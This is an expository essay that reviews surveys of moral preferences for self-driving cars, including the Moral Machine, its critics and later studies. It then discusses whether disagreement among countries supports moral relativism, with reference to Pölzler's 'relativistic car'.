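Suppose men make up 70% of the sample but half of the population, and spare women 6 points less often than women do. The sample then understates the preference for sparing women by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, which is a small error. The error would be larger if the gap were 30 points, or if several traits biased the average in the same direction.

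Awad and colleagues corrected for four traits in the United States, where they could compare their respondents with 15 million census records. They divided people into 300 cells by age (six levels), gender (two), income (five) and education (five). The Moral Machine data covered 280 of these cells, and the missing 20 contained less than 4% of the people in the census data. They then weighted each respondent by the cell's share of the census divided by its share of the sample. If women of a certain age, income and education make up 2% of the population but only 0.2% of the sample, each woman in the sample from that group gets a weight of ten.

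After reweighting, the estimates for the five strongest preferences kept their order and changed only slightly. Of the nine estimates, only the one for the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. Tang and colleagues' example of the swerving car involves this same choice. A tester who surveys people about it may get a different answer depending on who takes part.

Reweighting assumes that the people in a cell who visited the website resemble those who did not. A 60-year-old woman who plays an online game about self-driving cars may differ from most women her age, and giving her answers more weight would then make the estimate worse. The weights also leave out politics and religion. Awad and colleagues did not reweight the data for the other 129 countries, where the necessary data are harder to obtain. They did compare people who filled in the survey with visitors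 in general, and found preferences in the same direction and of similar strength.

The worldwide averages also depend on how much weight each country gets. Awad and colleagues weighted each country by its number of responses, which favours countries where many people took part, such as the United States. Equal weights would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting by population would give India and China the most. The researchers consider all three options defensible but open to criticism.

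### Later studies

Other surveys have mostly found modest demographic effects too. Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, asked two groups of 250 Korean students to imagine a car that drives itself but lets the driver take over in an emergency. The car is approaching a fork at 100 km/h, with a cliff on one side and a group of pedestrians on the other. If the car was about to go over the cliff, 88.2% of participants said they would take over, compared with 59.4% if it was about to hit the pedestrians. Sex and driving experience also affected some decisions, but less than the situation did. The participants were all students, with an average age of 23, so the study cannot show much about age or education.

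Political beliefs and attitudes to technology had minimal effects on people's preferences in a larger study of regulation. In *Multidimensional preference for technology risk regulation*, Hemesath and Tepe (2024) surveyed 1,188 people in the United States, 1,135 in Japan and 1,174 in Germany. Participants compared imaginary sets of rules for self-driving cars. The sets differed in product safety, government oversight, legal liability, data protection, human supervision, and whom the car should protect first. In all three countries, people preferred stricter safety rules and more legal responsibility for manufacturers. There were some cultural differences over privacy and whom to protect, but no systematic divide between the countries. Since participants judged whole packages of rules, the result does not show that conservatives and progressives would agree about a particular crash.

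In a Korean experiment, men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer self-driving cars that protect the driver rather than pedestrians. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, asked 1,032 people to choose between cars that differed in price, accident risk, who was liable for accidents, whether the algorithm was personalised, and whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians. Across the whole sample, whom the car protected had no significant effect on which car people preferred, while a lower accident risk and liability for the manufacturer or software developer made a car considerably more attractive.

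An overall effect near zero can mean that most people don't care about a feature, or that some want it and others reject it. In the second case, even a modest demographic difference could give two groups opposite majorities, as in the country where 52% of choices favour women. The participants were choosing a car to buy, and people may want a car that protects them without thinking that cars in general should protect their drivers first.

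## Do the surveys show what people want from self-driving cars?

Visitors to the Moral Machine who thought a car should ignore its victims' age could not say so directly, because every age dilemma made them choose between younger and older people. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this forced choice produced several of the preferences in the Moral Machine data. Awad and colleagues accept this argument for social status but not for age. Other critics object to how the website found its respondents, or to dilemmas in which it is certain who will die. Some researchers have since asked about everyday driving instead of crashes, and found much more agreement between countries.

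### An option to treat people equally

For their first study, Bigman and Gray recruited samples in the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. They asked eight general questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each Moral Machine attribute except humans versus pets. They randomly assigned participants to one of two sets of answers. One group of 1,129 people had to choose, for example, whether a car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other 1,223 people had a third option, to treat the lives of men and women equally.

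When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% did so for age. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives, where people still wanted to save more.

The 87.7% figure is much higher than anything in the Moral Machine data, where 50% to 65% of choices favoured women, depending on the country. Moral Machine dilemmas include other details that can outweigh gender, such as who is crossing legally and whether the car has to swerve. Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, so even a slight leaning towards women was enough to decide the answer. A large majority in a forced choice can therefore consist mostly of people with only a weak preference.

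Bigman and Gray also imagine a survey that forces people to choose between Black and white victims. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that people want to share the road with cars that act on it.

In the first study, the option to treat people equally did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. A second study, of 843 Americans from an online panel, therefore reworded this option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. The margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the study does not establish that a majority of Americans hold this view.

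In the third study, 993 Americans said which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car based its decisions only on structural features, such as the number of people. The other also used personal features, such as age, gender and status, and 89.9% rejected it. This is good evidence that people object to using all these personal features together, but weaker evidence that they object to each one. Someone who wanted cars to save children first, but found it outrageous to save the rich first, would also have rejected the second car.

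### The Moral Machine team's reply

In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's paper, Awad and colleagues accept that the measurement method can affect the results. They also point out that a respondent who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing between the pictures. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to 0 instead of 0.49.

A short calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a share *q* of respondents ignores a feature, while everyone else always spares the favoured side. Then

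AMCE = 1 − *q*.

If the others spare the favoured side less consistently, *q* must be smaller to produce the same AMCE, so at most 1 − AMCE of respondents ignored the feature. For age, that maximum is 51%, well below the roughly 80% who chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's first study. For gender, no country's AMCE is much above 0.3, so in every country about 70% of respondents or more may have ignored gender. The two data sets therefore conflict over age but hardly over gender.

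Even for age, the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Someone who wants cars to ignore age still has to click on one of the pictures, and may save the child just to break the tie. Awad and colleagues concede that their respondents could not explicitly state a preference for equality.

Awad and colleagues mainly criticise Bigman and Gray's wording. In the first study, the first two options contained the word "kill", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. Awad and colleagues say the third option could equally accurately have read "the self-driving car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that when Bigman and Gray worded this option less favourably in their second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of this drop could have come from the change of participants, since the second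 study had no Britons and used a convenience sample. Support for ignoring gender, fitness and status was also high enough to remain a majority despite the drop.

Awad and colleagues then present previously unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could place it in the middle if they wanted cars to value both equally. More than 99% of the users who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers 585,531 sets of answers.

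Most users placed the sliders on the side of humans, larger groups, younger people and people crossing legally, which matched four strong preferences from the dilemmas. They most often chose equality between women and men, fit and overweight people, pedestrians and passengers, and staying and swerving, for which the Moral Machine had found only weak preferences. The one clear discrepancy was social status, because users had tended to save people of high status in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that users had shown an implicit bias in the dilemmas that they would not want cars to act on.

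The sliders started at an estimate of the user's preference, calculated from their answers to the dilemmas, rather than in the middle. People often adjust too little from a starting point, so the sliders may have preserved some of the effect of the forced choice. Awad and colleagues checked this by looking only at sliders that users had moved, and found the same pattern. But those users may still have moved the sliders too little.

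Judging by the slider data, Bigman and Gray were right that answers to forced choices don't show how people want cars to treat gender, fitness or status. Awad and colleagues were right that people still prefer to save more lives when they aren't forced to choose, although Bigman and Gray had also found this. The two sides still disagree about age.

### What should an impartial car do?

If a car must hit either a man or a woman, treating them equally does not settle which one it hits. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore distinguish impartiality, which only forbids the car to consider certain features, from a decision rule, which determines what the car does. Staying on course, choosing at random and saving the most lives are all impartial rules, but who dies can depend on which one the car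 follows. If one pedestrian is on one side and three are on the other, a random choice gives the group of three the same chance of dying as the single pedestrian.

Sometimes one rule is not enough. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can save one by swerving left or the other by swerving right, but if it stays on course, both die. The rule to save the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine the direction, so the car needs a second rule, such as choosing at random.

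Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine dilemmas to find out which rules people prefer. The victims were a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person. The third option was always a specific rule instead of "treat equally". Participants chose this option 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random, and 61% when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

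The type of victim mattered more than the rule. The table compares the results with Bigman and Gray's second study and the Moral Machine sliders.

| Feature | Wanted the car to ignore it, Bigman and Gray's second study | Chose an impartial rule, Paulo and colleagues | Most common view on the sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equality |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Not asked | Equality |
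| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equality |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Save the young |

In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% of participants favoured equal treatment regardless of age. The share in favour of ignoring age ranges from 41% to 77% across three surveys. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this range, even though Paulo and colleagues had only 102 participants. They think the wording may be responsible, because "equally" leaves open what the car will do, while their own options stated it. In their study, everyone who rejected the impartial rule in the age dilemmas wanted to save the child.

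### Volunteers and repeat players

Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, notes that the Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers who could take part as often as they liked. They were not chosen to represent their countries. Repeated play probably matters little on average, since the data contain only about 17 decisions per person, little more than one session. But a few people who played many times could noticeably affect the results for a country with only a hundred or so respondents.

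Self-selection is harder to rule out, even by reweighting the data. An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* calls the lack of representative samples an important limitation that Awad and colleagues acknowledge.

Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group is a better check, because its members came from samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations. Their answers followed the same pattern as those of the Moral Machine's visitors, so self-selection probably did not produce the main preferences in these two countries. It could still distort comparisons between countries, for example if one country's visitors were mostly students and another's were not.

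Surveys other than the Moral Machine have also found differences between countries. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* compared the United Kingdom with Japan and found that Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for prioritising pedestrians. Communitarian values may explain this, but the study also mentions lower car ownership in Japan and public concern about accidents involving elderly drivers. If these are the real reasons, the difference could change within a few years.

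### Certain deaths and known victims

In a Moral Machine dilemma, the respondent knows exactly who will die in each case. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2020) lists such predetermined outcomes among the common criticisms of the trolley problem as a model for automated vehicles. Critics also say it allows only two choices, assumes perfect knowledge of the surroundings, and is unrealistic. Goodall thinks the limit of two choices mainly makes discussion easier, and worries that people use the trolley problem's weaknesses to dismiss all research on the ethics of automated vehicles.

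Krügel reports that almost every critical discussion of these surveys mentions that they leave out uncertainty about the outcome of a crash. In a real crash, the outcome depends on the weather, the road surface, the weight and speed of other vehicles and the health of the people involved, and the car cannot determine all of these. Schuessler's *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment* also criticizes the treatment of probability.

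Suppose that a self-driving car will certainly kill one pedestrian if it stays on course, while swerving has a one in four chance of killing three others and otherwise harms nobody. Swerving kills fewer people on average (0.75 instead of 1), but only swerving could kill three. Someone who always saved the larger group on the Moral Machine could reasonably choose either option, so their answers there do not predict what they would want the car to do when an outcome is uncertain.

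LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) questions another assumption, that designers should consider the same choice a single driver used to face. A manufacturer sets a rule for a whole fleet. If the crash above happened 1,000 times, cars that always swerved would kill about 750 people and cars that always stayed on course would kill 1,000. The choice looks like a gamble from inside one car, but the manufacturer can predict the total deaths fairly well, and people may judge the two situations differently.

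There is some evidence that uncertainty affects moral judgements. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) found that people's choices in common moral dilemmas were associated with how likely they thought the outcomes were, whatever the type of dilemma. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes experiments by Meder and colleagues on judgements about self-driving cars under risk and uncertainty, in which people clearly leaned towards having the car stay in its lane. Staying was also the most popular impartial rule in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Moral Machine respondents chose to have the car stay on course only about 53% of the time, so people may care more about staying than the Moral Machine suggests.

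Some philosophers doubt that a car could ever face such a choice. Krügel cites Davnall's argument that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable accident, and Himmelreich's argument that a car with enough control to choose between victims is unlikely to be in an unavoidable accident. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including the argument that they will not happen. Even if Keeling is right that these cases are relevant, people's preferences about deaths that are certain don't fully settle what a car should do when it has only probabilities.

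### Virtual reality

Clicking on a picture is also very different from driving, but people in simulated cars usually make choices like those on the Moral Machine. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) found this in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers, many of which used simulated cars. In most of the driving studies, people tried to minimise the total harm, and they tended to save children before older people. In one pair of experiments, with 85 and 93 participants, seeing a realistic scene instead of reading a text made little difference.

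Time pressure made more difference. In a study of 32 drivers who had two seconds to react in poor visibility, only 43% hit one pedestrian instead of five. When the other lane was empty, only 62.5% avoided the five. Hardly anyone thinks it right to run over five people when they could hit nobody, so these results reflect the limits of human reactions rather than moral preferences.

People's actions in virtual reality can also differ from what they say is right. In a virtual version of the Footbridge dilemma, 70% of participants pushed the person off the bridge, while only 20% chose the sacrifice in a survey. Researchers studying what people want from a car therefore have to decide whether to rely on actions or judgements. Judgements seem the better guide, because a manufacturer has time to think about a rule and doesn't need to copy a driver's split-second reaction.

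But more realistic scenes do not settle the dispute about equal treatment. A driver with a child on one side and an elderly person on the other still has to hit one of them, so a preference for sparing the child could again be a tie-breaker.

### Distributing risk in everyday traffic

A car affects other people's safety long before a crash. When it moves slightly to the left to give a cyclist more room, it comes closer to the oncoming traffic. Krügel argues that the ethical debate has mostly focused on who is harmed in unavoidable collisions, while engineers have focused on avoiding collisions. In Krügel's view, a car's driving decisions have to account for both the probability and the severity of an accident.

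Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, studied how almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries make this trade-off. Participants adjusted a self-driving car's position within its lane to distribute risk among the road users around it. The car was empty in some situations and carried passengers in others.

An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake in such a task. An empty self-driving car is driving between a car with five people on its left and a car with one person on its right, and a collision would kill everyone in the car it hits. If it stays in the middle, its chance of hitting each car is one in a million. If it moves to the right, its chance of hitting the five people falls to 0.5 in a million, but its chance of hitting the one person rises to 2 in a million.

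| Position | Collisions per million trips | Expected deaths per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 |
| Further right | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 4.5 |

Someone who only wants to avoid collisions keeps the car in the middle, while someone who also considers how severe a collision would be moves it to the right, which causes more collisions but fewer deaths.

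In all eight countries, the vast majority of participants considered both the probability and the severity of an accident. The weight they gave to each hardly differed between countries. Participants in no country gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify. Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on the ethics of risk than on the ethics of crashing.

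In the risk experiment, they also found no sign of the "social dilemma of autonomous vehicles" in any country. According to Krügel, the original evidence for this dilemma came from six online studies in 2016 by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, and they wanted other people to use such cars, but they preferred to buy a car that would always protect them. One explanation for the different results is that people will accept a slightly higher risk for the benefit of others but not certain death. It is also easy to be generous with a tiny and imaginary risk, so the risk experiment may not predict what people would buy.

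The contrast with the Moral Machine is weaker than it looks. Krügel and Uhl varied the likelihood and severity of accidents and the type of road user, but the Moral Machine's clusters of countries differed most clearly over other attributes, such as age and social status. Moral Machine respondents in every country agreed that saving more people is better. The agreement in the new experiment could therefore come from its choice of attributes rather than from asking about risk instead of crashes. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people in several countries how close a car should drive to a child and to an elderly person. Similar national averages can also hide disagreement within each country.

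### Judging ordinary drivers

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, looked at everyday situations in which nobody's life is at risk. They varied whether the driver seemed to be a good person (for example, rushing an injured passenger to hospital) or a bad one (for example, speeding under the influence of alcohol), whether the driver obeyed the traffic rules, and whether there was a collision. Participants either read a description of the scene or watched a simulation of it.

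For the first study, Cecchini and colleagues surveyed professional ethicists. They contacted nearly 4,000 people who had submitted work to a bioethics journal, and analysed the answers of 457, of whom 231 read descriptions and 226 watched videos. The second study showed more immersive, 360-degree simulations to people without training in ethics. In both studies, the driver's character strongly and consistently affected how acceptable participants found the behaviour. The effects of breaking a rule or causing a collision were less robust, and all three effects depended partly on whether participants read or watched the scene.

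The ethicists also tended to agree with each other, whether they favoured theories based on character, duties or consequences. Cecchini and colleagues see this as support for programming cars according to shared moral judgements. That seems too optimistic. Each of the survey's 16 versions had only about 29 of the 457 ethicists, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences between supporters of different theories. It also did not compare countries. The driver's character, which influenced people's judgements most consistently, is also hard to transfer to a car, because a car has a driving style but no motives.

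Ordinary driving also raises moral disagreements. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists reasons that could justify a car's behaviour, including adapting to local norms about who gives way and upholding legal standards where local habits are unsafe. These two reasons conflict where drivers routinely ignore a pedestrian crossing, and agreement about how to distribute risk doesn't settle which one the car should follow.

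### Which disagreements remain?

The preference for saving more people appears with every method used to test it, from forced choices and sliders to virtual reality. People also mostly reject distinctions by gender, fitness and social status when explicitly given the option. The Moral Machine found that respondents in some countries favour women or people of high status more strongly than respondents elsewhere. That difference is therefore poor evidence that these countries want different cars, since it may only show how people break ties.

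Disagreement about age is more persistent. The majority view changes with the wording, but in each of the three surveys that offered an impartial option, more than a fifth of participants disagreed with the majority. Americans also seem to be divided over whether a car should put law-abiding people first. People's answers about whether to protect passengers or pedestrians depend on whether they are asked what is right or what they would buy, and on whether death is certain or only a small risk.

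It is still unclear whether countries really disagree about age, because Bigman and Gray tested equal treatment only in the United States and the United Kingdom. National AMCEs for age range from 0.32 to 0.64. This gap could arise if 64% of respondents in one country always saved the young, 32% did so in the other, and everyone else ignored age. Almost nobody in either country would then favour the old, and the countries would differ only in how many people want age to count at all. The gap could also arise if more respondents in the second country preferred to save the old. Forced choices cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but a survey conducted in all three clusters with an option for equal treatment could.

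## Does moral disagreement mean that no universal standard exists?

People disagree about some moral questions about self-driving cars no matter how researchers ask them. One example is whether a car should spare a child before an elderly person. This disagreement does not show that the question has no correct answer. People also disagree about whether the Earth is older than four thousand years, and one side is wrong. Disagreement implies that no answer is correct for everyone only if we add a further premise about what morality is.

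### Universalism, relativism and nihilism

*The Relativistic Car* (Pölzler, 2021) discusses a case from the Moral Machine in which a car's brakes fail. The car will kill a boy crossing against the signal if it stays on course, or an adult crossing legally if it swerves. Suppose most people in country A think the car should hit the boy, while most in country B think it should hit the adult.

Moral universalism is the view that moral truths hold for everyone, whatever their society believes. If it is correct, countries A and B cannot both be right. Moral relativism is the view that moral truth depends on a group's beliefs or practices, so it may be right for the car to hit the boy in A and the adult in B. Moral nihilism is the view that there are no moral truths, so neither country is right.

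Universalism allows the right action to vary with the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of someone who judges polygamy by its consequences, and so thinks it right in a society where it does good and wrong in one where it does harm. Both judgements could be true for everyone. Similarly, a universalist could want cars to drive more slowly in cities where people often step into the road.

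Universalists also don't have to claim that every moral question has an answer. Enoch's *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* defines moral realism as claiming only that some objective moral truths exist. A universalist can likewise hold that aiming cars at an ethnic minority is wrong everywhere, while admitting that the choice between the boy and the adult may have no correct answer.

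### The argument from moral diversity

Pölzler calls the argument from moral diversity the best-known and most powerful argument for relativism. Applied to cars, it runs as follows:

1. Societies hold conflicting moral beliefs about what a self-driving car should do in some crashes.
2. If the same moral truths held for everyone, at least one society in each conflict would be mistaken.
3. It is implausible that whole societies are so often mistaken about morality.
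4. The conflicts make more sense if each society has its own moral truth.
5. Therefore, moral truth is probably relative to a society.

The conclusion is only probable because the argument relies on relativism being the best explanation of the conflicts, and a better explanation would defeat it.

The Moral Machine gives the first premise only modest support, because countries mostly shared the same preferences and differed in how strongly they held them. Countries could still reach opposite judgements about the boy and the adult if they weighed the boy's youth against the adult's legal crossing differently.

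Universalists often reply that people who seem to disagree about morality really disagree about facts. *Moral Disagreement* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the example that people may have opposing views on the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects. This reply is weaker against the Moral Machine than against most surveys, because the website showed everyone exactly who would die. Respondents could still make different assumptions about the pedestrians. For example, they might see a jaywalker as reckless if their own city has many safe crossings, but as having little choice if it has few.

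Universalists also attribute moral disagreement to bias and error. Self-interest, prejudice and too little reflection can mislead people, and a whole society can share a prejudice, as many societies that accepted slavery did. The results on social status fit this explanation, since the preference for people of high status largely disappeared when people used the Moral Machine's sliders. The preference for the young persisted, so reflection may not remove the disagreement about age.

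Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even among people who were well informed, unbiased and careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possible examples. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi, a Native American people, and concluded that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways that different factual beliefs could not explain. More recently, John Doris and colleagues pointed to research showing that certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute this to a "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many Southern settlers came from herding communities, where a reputation for retaliating discouraged cattle theft.

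Northerners and Southerners don't seem to disagree about any fact here, so better information might not end their disagreement. A universalist can answer that neither group has examined its moral beliefs systematically. Professional philosophers have done so and still disagree. Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up hope of agreement, because people have pursued moral reasoning independently of religion for only a short time. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as an error. Some think that emotions distort moral judgement, while others think that emotions can inform it. Until they settle such questions, nobody can say with confidence how much moral disagreement is radical.

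Even radical disagreement would not favour relativism over nihilism. In 1977, the philosopher John Mackie used the variety of moral codes to argue that there are no moral facts. He thought that people's moral beliefs reflect their way of life, so that they approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Awad and colleagues explained attitudes to jaywalking in a similar way, by how often people see others break rules. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, explaining why people hold a belief leaves open whether it is true, false or true only for them.

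The argument may also undermine relativism itself. Philosophers disagree about whether relativism is true, and they seem unlikely to reach agreement. If lasting disagreement meant that a question had no universal answer, this question would have none either. Relativists can reply that reason can settle disputes about the nature of morality but not moral disputes themselves, though they would have to show this.

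Pölzler's second argument for relativism is based on what ordinary people think. In a study he ran with Jennifer Wright, many more participants thought that both sides of a moral disagreement can be right than thought that only one side, or neither, can be. Results from other studies are more mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more likely to think there is an objective answer about robbery than about abortion, and more likely to think so when the people who disagree share a culture. All of these studies show how people understand moral claims, but people could be wrong about that.

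Relativism therefore remains possible, but the argument from diversity does not establish it. The argument would be stronger if people still disagreed after correcting their factual beliefs and examining their biases, but the Moral Machine was not designed to test whether they would.

### The relativistic car

Pölzler asks how a manufacturer should program a car if relativism is true. The resulting "relativistic car" does whatever most people in the surrounding society believe is right, so it hits the boy in country A and the adult in country B.

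The car follows the moral beliefs of the society where it is driving at the time, not those of the manufacturer's society, because it is local people whose lives depend on the program. Individual owners don't decide either, unlike in proposals for an "ethical knob" that would let each owner choose a setting. Local beliefs override local habits when the two conflict. If most drivers in a city fail to stop at crossings but most people there believe that drivers ought to stop, the car stops.

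A developer would still have to decide whether to count someone's immediate reaction or their view after careful thought as their belief, and the choice can change the car's behaviour. For example, Bigman and Gray's participants mostly saved women when they had to choose between women and men, but wanted equal treatment when that was an option. A relativistic car based on the first answer would favour women, while one based on the second would ignore gender. The developer would also have to decide whether a bare majority is enough.

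Pölzler expects people to be more willing to buy and permit relativistic cars, because these cars do what people consider right. Human error causes most road accidents, so adopting self-driving cars faster would save lives. A single worldwide program would largely reflect the moral views of the main car-making countries, such as the United States, Germany and Japan, and people elsewhere might resent this as moral colonialism. Relativistic cars avoid this problem, and all the cars within a society still follow the same rule. This matters because cars that react differently in the same pile-up could cause more deaths.

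The prediction about acceptance is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In Kim, Cho and colleagues' Korean experiment, accident risk mattered more overall to people's choice of car than whom the car protected.

Another claimed advantage of relativism is that developers would know how to look for the answer. A universalist has to choose between competing moral theories, such as utilitarianism (which aims for the greatest total happiness) and deontology (which is based on duties), whereas a relativist only has to find out what most people believe. Pölzler admits that this is difficult too, because it requires representative samples, realistic scenarios and new surveys whenever opinions change.

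Frequent changes to the program would also make misuse easier to hide. A government or company could reword the questions, survey only convenient groups or invent data. Udo Di Fabio, who led a German commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, has worried that China might program cars to spare people with high scores in its social-credit system, which rewards behaviour that the state considers civic.

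None of the advantages depends on relativism being true. Pölzler assumes that universalist cars would behave roughly the same everywhere, apart from following local laws. But a universalist who believes that people everywhere should have a say in the risks they face may also want cars to follow local opinion, and could then build the same car as a relativist for different reasons.

### Crossing a border

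Suppose a relativistic car drives from Russia, which belongs to the Moral Machine's Western cluster, into China, which belongs to the Eastern cluster. In each country it must hit either a boy who is crossing illegally or an adult who is crossing legally. Pölzler concludes that the car should give less weight to sparing the boy in China than in Russia. To use invented numbers, suppose people in both countries give legal crossing a weight of 4, but youth has a weight of 5 in Russia and 3 in China. The car would then hit the adult in Russia and the boy in China. If both pedestrians were crossing legally, it would spare the boy in both countries, because people in both prefer to save the young.

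Traffic laws change at borders, so a car's moral rules could too, even though the boy's life would then depend on which side he is on. The choice of whose beliefs to follow is harder to justify. Pölzler adopts appraiser relativism, in which the truth of a moral judgement depends on the society of the person making it. If a Russian and a Chinese observer disagree about a crash in China, each can be right by the standards of their own society, and the theory does not determine which of them the car should follow. Pölzler chooses the local society because the program affects its members most. That is a sensible reason, but it is also a moral principle about who should decide, and he seems to apply it to every society.

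It is also unclear where one society ends and another begins. If each of the Moral Machine's clusters counts as one society, the car needs only two settings for age, one for the Eastern cluster and one for everywhere else. If Bavaria and South Carolina count as societies, the car may need hundreds or thousands.

### When a majority would sacrifice a minority

Suppose that 80% of people in a society believe that cars should always hit members of an ethnic minority first. If the majority's beliefs determine what is right, a car in that society ought to do so, and a member of the minority who says this is wrong is mistaken.

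Pölzler thinks the most plausible version of relativism is a more limited one. He follows the philosopher David Wong, who thinks that human nature and the human condition limit which moralities can be true. Societies could then differ about the boy and the adult, but no society could make it right for cars always to favour men or white people. This avoids the terrible result, but only by accepting some universal standards. People would then disagree about what the limits are, for example whether they rule out distinctions by age.

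Pölzler also thinks that few societies would want strongly racist or sexist programs, and that human rights law would sometimes prevent them. This makes such programs less likely but does not explain what would be wrong with them. Less extreme cases could be more common. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, imagine a population in which 70% are elderly and the majority votes for cars to save the elderly before the young. Everyone has a vote, but the larger group can use its votes to shift the danger onto the smaller one.

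Pölzler thinks there are plausible arguments for universalism, relativism and nihilism, and that nobody can be sure which is true. Given this metaethical uncertainty, he wants designers to give significant weight to consequences that are easier to establish, such as how quickly people would adopt the cars. The relativistic car seems preferable to him on these grounds, though he does not ultimately endorse it. But uncertainty also counts against the car in the case of the minority. If there is a reasonable chance that killing people for their ethnicity is wrong everywhere, a designer has a strong reason not to build a car that does it, even if most local customers would approve.

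### From survey results to what a car ought to do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that inferring what ought to happen from facts alone is a mistake, which they call the naturalistic fallacy. In their view, a designer would make this mistake by programming cars to spare the young just because most people would. They compare this to arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest.

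The designer could fill the gap with another premise, such as that machines ought to reflect people's actual values. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people's values can be bad. Most people cheat a little, and some societies have condoned slavery. The Moral Machine did not include race in its dilemmas. If designers leave race out because racial bias is wrong, they are relying on a moral principle that did not come from the survey. Kim and colleagues argue that designers should also examine the other preferences on moral grounds.

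A relativist can answer that whatever a society believes to be right is right for that society, so a good survey does show what a car there ought to do. But the relativist's premise is a philosophical claim, and no survey of opinions about crashes can establish it.

Public opinion can matter even if it does not determine what is right. The philosopher John Harris has compared the Moral Machine to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues agree that majorities can be wrong, but reply that moral philosophers can be too. They cite research that found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the order and wording of questions. They add that democratic lawmakers may take public preferences into account as long as the resulting laws respect fundamental rights. Jean-François Bonnefon,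 one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, says the aim was never to use polls to decide what cars ought to do. But he thinks citizens should have had a chance to state their preferences when experts on the German ethics commission disagreed.

Acceptance also has practical effects. If people reject a rule so strongly that they refuse to use or allow self-driving cars, the cars cannot prevent any accidents. This argument does not commit the naturalistic fallacy, because it includes the moral premise that preventing deaths is good. It can justify some compromise with public opinion but does not show how much. Himmelreich (2020) points out in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* that social scientists can measure a disagreement, but how to resolve it is another moral question on which people will disagree.

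### Shared values in a different order

Wong thinks different true moralities often share values, such as individual rights and the good of society, but prioritize them differently. Two psychological theories describe a similar pattern in what people believe.

According to the moral foundations theory of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, humans have six innate moral "modules" that develop differently in different cultures. In Pölzler's summary, many people in the West base their moral judgements mainly on care, fairness and liberty, while people in other cultures also strongly emphasise loyalty, authority and purity. He expects this to influence judgements about self-driving cars, such as whether they should favour people of high status.

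The theory does not clearly predict the direction of that influence. In the Moral Machine data, the preference for sparing people of high status, which one might expect among people who value authority, was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Psychologists also disagree about whether the modules are innate and whether there are six of them. Some think people condemn disloyalty or impurity because they see it as harmful, which would make concern about harm the basis of all six.

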